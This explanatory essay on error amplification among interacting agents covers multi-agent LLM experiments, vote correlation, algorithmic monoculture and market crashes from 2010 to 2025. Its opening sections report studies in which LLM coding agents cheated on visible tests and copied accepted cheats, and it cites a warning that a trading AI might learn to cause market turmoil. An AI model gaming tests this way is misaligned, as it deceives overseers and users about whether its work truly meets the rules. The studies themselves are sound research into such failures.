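Comparing 7% with 94% overstates the effect of the example, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were told this and had nothing to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. But the example also had a large effect of its own, since 68 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat when Vaid left it in the record and removed that sentence from the instructions.

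With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted agent had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. One cheating neighbour was often enough to make an agent cheat, whereas an agent in the consensus games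 described earlier changes colour only when at least half its neighbours seem to favour the other colour.

The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents got a second problem and an empty record within the same conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

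Interaction clearly did harm in these experiments, but the errors that spread were large, since each cheat completely violated an explicit rule. An agent whose only objective is to pass the tests loses nothing by cheating, so the fault is in its objective rather than its skill. The experiments show that testing each agent alone can badly underestimate how often agents will misbehave in a team.

### Questions and checks between agents

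Some remedies are meant to stop an error when one agent hands its work to another. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs from teams of agents and sorted the errors at these handoffs into four types. Distorted intermediate results made up 37%, missing information 29%, unclear references 27%, and tasks given to an agent without the right skills 7%. They then trained a small model to read each message and, when necessary, ask one of the agents a short question before work continued.

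Across four team frameworks and five sets of problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the questions raised average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 to ask them raised scores by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but at a much higher cost. The agents themselves ran on the weaker GPT-4o mini, so GPT-5 may have helped partly by supplying better ideas. But on one set of mathematics problems, scores rose by 1.4 points when GPT-4o mini asked the questions and 1.8 when GPT-5 did, so most of the gain on that set did not depend on a stronger model. A single question resolved 83% of cases where information was missing, but only 50% of cases where the agent lacked the right skills.

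Another option is to have a coordinator check the work. In the 100-step chain, a coordinator that caught and corrected three quarters of the wrong steps would raise the chance of success from 37% to 78%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams with a coordinator did better than separate agents on five of the six types of task, but they clearly outperformed a single agent only at financial analysis. A coordinator can also spread its own mistakes to every agent, just as statements planted in central agents spread in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

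Finding an error does not help much if other agents can still see and use it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed other agents a method that worked. Of the 172 agents that saw these cheats, 59 went on to cheat.

Xie and colleagues found something similar when they tested a system that splits messages into separate claims, checks them, and sends false ones back for correction. It kept planted false claims out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how much it checked. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the success rate was 32%. When the system could check claims but not block them, the rate was 3%, about the same as with no protection. The most thorough version used more than four times as much text per successful run as self-review did.

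Warnings from honest agents can help too. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings can fail when the official record marks the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Yu and colleagues' model may also help choose where to intervene. They disabled one agent's function in each team, which left accuracy at about 17%, then used the model to choose one agent and restored its instructions. Accuracy rose to about 31%, close to the 32% of a team with no disabled agent. In another experiment, giving retrieved evidence to one agent chosen with the model raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more text.

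### Voting and correlated errors

Several agents can also do the same step separately and accept the majority answer. If three agents each have an independent 1% chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. The majority can be wrong only if two agents also give the same wrong answer, so this is an upper limit. If three agents voted on every step of the 100-step chain, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 97%.

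This calculation depends on independence, and copies of the same model are likely to find the same questions difficult. Patel and colleagues allow for this with a model in which all the agents share the same result with probability ρ and err independently otherwise. If p is each agent's error rate and P is the chance of a wrong majority under independence, the chance becomes

ρp + (1 − ρ)P.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. Patel and colleagues at the company Lyzr report a correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 when the runs use more randomness, and 0.08 between models from different families. The table applies these figures to three agents with a 1% error rate.

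| Agents | Correlation | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that 100 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.03% | 97% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.11% | 90% |
| One model, more randomness | 0.18 | 0.20% | 81% |
| One model | 0.42 | 0.44% | 65% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 1% | 37% |

As with the average error in the variance formula given earlier, adding more agents does not remove the shared part of the error. With a correlation of 0.08 and an error rate of 1%, the chance of a wrong majority cannot fall below 0.08%, so a thousand voters would do only slightly better than three.

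The correlation between pairs of agents is also not enough to determine the chance of a wrong majority. At a correlation of 0.08, that chance among three agents is about 0.09% if they only ever fail alone or all together, but 0.27% if they sometimes fail in pairs and never all at once. The second figure exceeds the value from the formula that Patel and colleagues present as an upper limit.

Their results also conflict with the correlations they report. They claim that voting among up to 13 agents that each err 5% of the time leaves 3.4 errors per million, and that this is still possible with a correlation of up to 0.99. By their formula, a correlation of 0.08 would leave at least 4,000 errors per million, and reaching 3.4 would require a correlation of at most about 0.00005. They report an error rate of 0.11% for five agents, which is close to what independent errors would give, whereas a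 correlation of 0.08 would give about 0.5%. The measured correlations are therefore best treated as rough illustrations, and the reliability figures as unproven.

Agents should vote before they see one another's answers, so that their errors stay as independent as possible. If Vaid's agents had voted after seeing an accepted cheat, they would have confirmed it almost every time. Using different models gives no protection if they all read the same false document, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments with a shared error.

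A designer may do better with less accurate agents if their errors are less correlated. By the same formula, three models from different families, each with an error rate of 1.5% and a correlation of 0.08, produce a wrong majority 0.18% of the time. Three copies of a more accurate model, with an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.42, produce one 0.44% of the time.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

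Separate firms can face the same problem without voting or exchanging messages. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, and each ranks them using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be more accurate than the recruiters and each firm can do better by using it whatever the other does, yet hiring is worse overall when both firms use it.

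Suppose, for example, that one applicant is worth 1 to whichever firm hires them and the others are worth 0. The two firms choose in random order. Each firm's recruiter recognises the best applicant 80% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. The algorithm recognises the best applicant 90% of the time, but when it fails, it fails for both firms. The table gives each firm's expected payoff.

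| Firm 1, firm 2 | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, recruiter | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Algorithm, recruiter | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Recruiter, algorithm | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Algorithm, algorithm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both use it, and the total falls from 0.96 to 0.90. The total falls because the algorithm's mistakes, though rarer than a recruiter's, affect both firms at once. Two recruiters both miss the best applicant 4% of the time, while firms sharing the algorithm both miss that applicant 10% of the time. If one firm kept its recruiter, it would lose 0.01 but raise the total by 0.08.

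## Trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another

The firms in the hiring example did worse because they shared an algorithm. Different algorithms can also cause problems if each keeps reacting to what the other has just done. A simple example involved two booksellers in 2011, and there have been larger, less clear-cut examples in financial markets.

### A book about flies for $24 million

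In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. The two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011).

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the rules behind these prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

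0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

After n rounds, each price was 1.2684ⁿ times its starting value. It rose by about 27% a round and doubled roughly every three rounds.

| Round | profnath ($ million) | bordeebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 5.68 | 7.22 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

The calculation reproduces the prices Eisen recorded, including the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) dates the start of Eisen's observations to 8 April, which fits ten rounds at about one a day.

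The product of the two multipliers alone determines whether prices explode, so it plays the same role as the largest eigenvalue in the model of errors in a team. If bordeebook's markup had been less than 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have drifted down. With any larger markup, prices grow until somebody steps in. On 19 April, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Under the same rules, prices would have taken about 51 rounds to return to their peak.

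Each rule made some sense by itself. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitors. Bordeebook probably had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it had to charge enough to cover buying the book elsewhere. Either rule would have produced a reasonable price against a rival with a fixed price of $100, so the runaway increase came from the interaction between the two rules.

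The harm was small, though. A seller that asks a million dollars for a $100 book gives up its whole profit on that book, but that is only perhaps a few dozen dollars. Customers could still buy a used copy, so the group's loss was not much more than the two sellers' combined forgone profits, and the amplification factor was probably close to 1. A price ceiling in either program would have prevented that loss.

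### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, although no news explained either move. Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published a joint report on their investigation of the crash, available on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index at the centre of the crash. One contract was worth about $55,000. The main events were as follows, in New York time.

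| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated programme to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 | The E-mini begins to fall rapidly |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
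| 2:46 to 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level before the crash |

The programme sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts that traded extremely often and held few contracts at a time. The combined net holdings of these fast traders never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. The two groups could therefore have absorbed about two minutes of the programme's sales. After that, a fast trader that bought a contract soon had to sell it, often to another fast trader, so contracts changed hands quickly without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them.

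Long-term investors sold about 30,000 more E-mini contracts than other long-term investors bought. Other traders bought most of this excess and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

The programme also created a feedback loop. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so trading among the fast traders increased its sales. If each contract it sold changed hands k times within a minute, each sale would lead to 0.09k more sales in the next minute. With k at 5, one extra sale would eventually grow to about 1.8 sales in total. The loop could sustain itself only if k exceeded 11, so it may have sped up the selling but is unlikely to have driven the crash alone.

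### What caused the 2010 crash

The regulators attributed the crash to a very large order that reached an already nervous market with few buyers. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) stressed that combination and concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The exchange, CME, defended the seller in a statement that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduces. CME pointed out that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The programme also sold its remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, mostly while the price was rising, which is further evidence that the order's size cannot explain the crash.

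Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used data from about 400,000 orders in individual shares to estimate how far a sale of this size should have moved the price. They predicted a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%, more than eight times as large. Their method is rough, predicting almost twice the actual fall for 1929 and about half the actual fall for the main crash of 1987. But the 2010 crash was proportionally its largest miss of the five cases, and the second largest was another very rapid sale, by George Soros in 1987. This supports Kyle and Obizhaeva's suggestion that the speed of selling added to the fall.

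In 2015, US prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large sell orders that he allegedly meant to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined all E-mini orders, timed to the nearest millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship to later price changes. They concluded that Sarao probably did not cause the crash and that the regulators' explanation fits the data, but they could not rule out that some algorithms reacted to such distant orders.

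Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation in a third paper, *The Flash Crash*. Traders normally keep the E-mini and the matching exchange-traded fund at nearly the same price by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen present evidence that this trading broke down, so the seller could reach only the buyers in one market. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the link between the two markets weakened before the price dropped, and the fund company sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown.

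An early version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version finds that the relationship between their trades and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three previous days. These findings can both be true, because a rule such as "never hold more than a few hundred contracts" does no harm when other buyers are waiting but speeds up a fall when there are none. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

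Interaction therefore made the crash much worse, but the errors behind it were probably not small. The seller made a serious mistake by ignoring the price. If a more patient programme had sold at an average price 2% higher, the seller would have gained about $80 million. Keeping small positions was probably close to optimal for the fast traders, but nobody can check this because, as Aldrich and colleagues explain, researchers do not have the specifications of the algorithms active that day.

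A crash might still have happened if every choice had been exact. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which market makers find it costly to be present all the time. They therefore rationally choose to hold too little to absorb an occasional rush of selling, and prices crash without anyone making an error.

The social loss is also hard to measure. Someone who sold an Accenture share for one cent lost nearly $40, but the buyer gained the same amount, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Share values fell by hundreds of billions of dollars for a few minutes, but this was not a loss to society in the sense used for the amplification factor.

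### Similar funds that sold at once

The 2010 crash lasted minutes, but a slower version in August 2007 lasted several days. It hit funds that used computer models to buy shares they considered cheap and bet against shares they considered expensive. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites press reports that a Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7% by about 10 August, a Highbridge fund had lost 18%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

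Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because of losses in an unrelated market. Its sales lowered the value of similar portfolios at other funds. Those funds then had to reduce their borrowing, so they sold too, and the losses spread.

The strength of this loop depends on how much the funds borrow. Suppose each fund tries to keep its holdings at L times its own capital. If the holdings lose a small fraction x of their value, the fund must sell a fraction (L − 1)x of them. Let κ be the fraction by which prices would fall if all the funds sold everything. Their sales then cause a further loss of about κ(L − 1)x, so each round of losses is κ(L − 1) times the one before. The table assumes a κ of 0.1.

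| Holdings relative to capital, L | Multiple per round | Total fall after an initial fall of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 12 | 1.1 | grows until the funds run out of holdings or new buyers arrive |

At L = 8, the total fall would wipe out about a quarter of each fund's capital. If twice as much money followed the same strategy, κ would double and the loop would run away even at that level of borrowing. A fund that checks only its own portfolio cannot detect this danger, because κ depends on what other funds hold.

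Khandani and Lo could not observe the funds' trades, so they looked for signs of them in public prices. They used about 805 million trades in 1,500 companies' shares to calculate what typical portfolios of this kind would have earned. The results suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. A simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen, lost money that week but made money before and after. Khandani and Lo infer that firms that normally trade this way withdrew starting on 8 August, which left the funds with fewer buyers. Prices rebounded strongly on 10 August, as one would expect if forced selling rather than bad news had moved them.

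There is good evidence that the funds interacted, but a fund that sells because its lender insists is not making an error. The loop in the table would work just as well if every fund chose perfectly within its borrowing limits. The best candidate for a small shared error is the funds' view of risk. Matthew Rothman, an analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo, said that risk models had understated the danger because they did not account for such funds' effects on one another. If so, the funds resembled the investors with a shared mood described earlier. But the size of the misjudgement is unknown because the funds' positions are confidential. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses speculative, and Kyle and Obizhaeva left August 2007 out of their study because nobody has published the size of the sales.

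### One firm's faulty code

Knight Capital's loss in 2012 can be explained by a fault in its own system, without a feedback loop between trading algorithms. The SEC found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened on 1 August, an old function on that server kept sending orders after earlier ones had been filled. It ran for about 45 minutes and left Knight with billions of dollars' worth of shares it had not meant to trade.

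Knight lost only about $115 per order on average, but it bore all of these losses itself, so they added up to one large private loss, like the traveller's million small detours in the road example. Much of the money went to the traders on the other side of Knight's orders. Society therefore lost less than Knight did, and the amplification factor was below 1.

### Forced selling in October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency markets had a wave of forced selling like that of August 2007, but much faster and carried out by software. President Trump's announcement of a 100% tariff on Chinese imports triggered it. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. On the Binance exchange, a smaller token called ATOM briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent.

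Many traders had bought *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no end date. A trader who puts up $10,000 as collateral can hold a $100,000 position, and a fall of 10% wipes out the collateral. To protect itself, the exchange automatically closes the position shortly before that point, usually by selling. The sale lowers the price, which may cause the exchange to close other traders' positions too.

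Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* dates the start of the main cascade to 20:50 UTC. Exchanges closed $6.93 billion of positions in the next 40 minutes, nearly half of that in a single minute, and $9.89 billion over 14 hours. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) gives a higher total of over $19 billion in 24 hours. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds* reports that at least 1.6 million accounts lost positions.

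These amounts are the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. If traders had borrowed enough to hold positions worth ten times their collateral, they would have put up about $1.9 billion of their own money for $19 billion of positions. Some of that money went to traders who had bet that prices would fall.

The exchanges strengthened the loop in two ways. Many let traders use one pool of collateral for all their positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* explains that this is efficient in calm markets, since gains on one position cover losses on another, but that in a crisis it exposes a whole portfolio to losses on its weakest asset. A fall in one small token could therefore force the sale of a trader's other holdings. Some exchanges' websites also froze, so traders could not add collateral or reduce their positions in time.

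When a losing trader's collateral runs out and nobody will take over the position at an acceptable price, an exchange can close profitable positions on the other side. This is called *auto-deleveraging*. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) counts 16 rounds on the exchange Hyperliquid between 21:16 and 21:27, during which the exchange liquidated about $2.1 billion of positions. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that many accounts were closed within five minutes. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange without further sales in the open market, but a trader who had used the closed position to offset a risk elsewhere is now exposed to that risk and may have to sell something else.

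*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the loop as *subcritical*, meaning that each forced sale set off fewer than one further forced sale on average. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, one forced sale would become five in total before the cascade died out. The booksellers' multiplier of 1.27 was above 1, so their loop had no such limit. On this reading, the cascade greatly enlarged the shock from the tariff news but could not have kept going without it. The paper places the loop inside a first-order transition, the physics term for an abrupt change of state such as boiling, so a sudden change in the market as a whole also mattered.

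The measurement rests on a single event, because the detailed trading records begin in May 2025. Evidence from earlier cascades is only indirect. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) compares seven cascades since 2022. Before five of them, small price disturbances took increasingly long to fade, a common sign that a system is close to a tipping point. The other two, the largest cascade in October 2025 and a smaller crash in February 2025, both followed news about tariffs. This sign did not appear before either one, so a monitoring system based on it would have missed them.

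The automatic sales worked as the exchanges had designed them to, so the exchanges would not count them as errors. Traders who borrowed heavily may have made a mistake or been unlucky, and position data cannot show which. The record of events also has gaps. Binance no longer publishes its individual liquidations, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that Hyperliquid's public data omit parts of its settlement process. Studies that test other closing rules on these data keep the actual prices fixed, so they cannot show how a different rule would have changed the cascade. The events of October 2025 are strong evidence that automated selling can trigger more automated selling, but they do little to show that small errors were responsible.

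### Whether pauses help

A *circuit breaker* interrupts such a loop by pausing trading. The one that paused trading in the E-mini in 2010 takes effect when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. During the pause, traders can place and cancel orders but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

The best-known evidence for trading pauses is the timing of the 2010 recovery. The price fell by nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the five-second pause and began to recover almost as soon as it ended. If the problem was a brief shortage of buyers, the pause may have been long enough for some of them to return.

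Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery, within seconds of the pause. As the crash began, reports of trades in the largest exchange-traded fund reached the market later and later, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required these reports to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues regard this finding as preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to catch up. Because the two events were so close together, this one episode cannot show whether the pause, the labels or both caused the recovery.

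The pause also covered only one market. Accenture's shares collapsed after the E-mini had started to recover, when automatic orders from small investors met very few buyers. In the following years, US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares, and on 24 August 2015 exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in a few hundred shares and funds. A fund is hard to value when some of the shares it holds are not trading, so traders who would normally have bought underpriced funds had reason to hold back.

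Circuit breakers failed most clearly in China, where, from January 2016, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Investors who expect a market to close have a reason to sell before it does, which makes the closure more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can raise volatility in this way even if all investors are rational.

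US rules leave a wider gap between the thresholds, with 15-minute pauses after falls of 7% and 13%. Prices triggered the first pause on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the second threshold on any of them. That is consistent with the pauses having helped, though nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

A trading pause helps most when buyers exist but need time to arrive. It helps much less when a fund has to repay its lender, because the fund still has to sell when trading resumes. The selling on 6 August 2007 lasted three and a half hours, so a five-second pause would hardly have mattered. In such cases, limits on borrowing weaken the loop more directly. In the example with κ at 0.1, lowering L from 10 to 8 reduces the total fall from 10% to 3.3%.

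### Language-model traders and the official view

The algorithms in these events mostly followed fixed rules. Traders based on language models might behave differently, and researchers have begun to test them in simulated markets.

In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models the same tasks that earlier experimenters had used to study herding in people. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and sees what previous traders have done. The models relied more on their own clues than people had and were less likely to follow the crowd for no good reason, which would make bubbles rarer. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when herding was the best choice.

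Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a more complete simulated stock market in the same year, with language models acting as value investors, trend followers and market makers. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could lead many models to trade in the same direction. By the variance formula given earlier, even weakly correlated errors would not cancel out, however many models traded.

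The two studies are compatible. Models in the herding experiments choose whether to copy others, and they seem to copy less than people do. But models that share training data or instructions can still make the same trade without copying anyone. Neither study measures how much each model loses through its errors, so neither can show amplification.

Official bodies have focused on the same danger. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in similar ways under stress, which would amplify shocks. Something close to this happened in August 2007. The committee also said that an autonomous trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. The harm would then come from the system having the wrong objective rather than from a small error.

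The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI and lacked much of the data they needed. To assess amplification, they would have to know what each algorithm was designed to achieve and what else it could have done, as well as what it traded.

Even without that knowledge, regulators can reduce the risk from borrowing, which strengthens the loop whether people or programs do the trading. Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks' trading-firm exposures* reported in September 2026 that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England were looking more closely at banks' dealings with large trading firms after losses at one of them, Jane Street.
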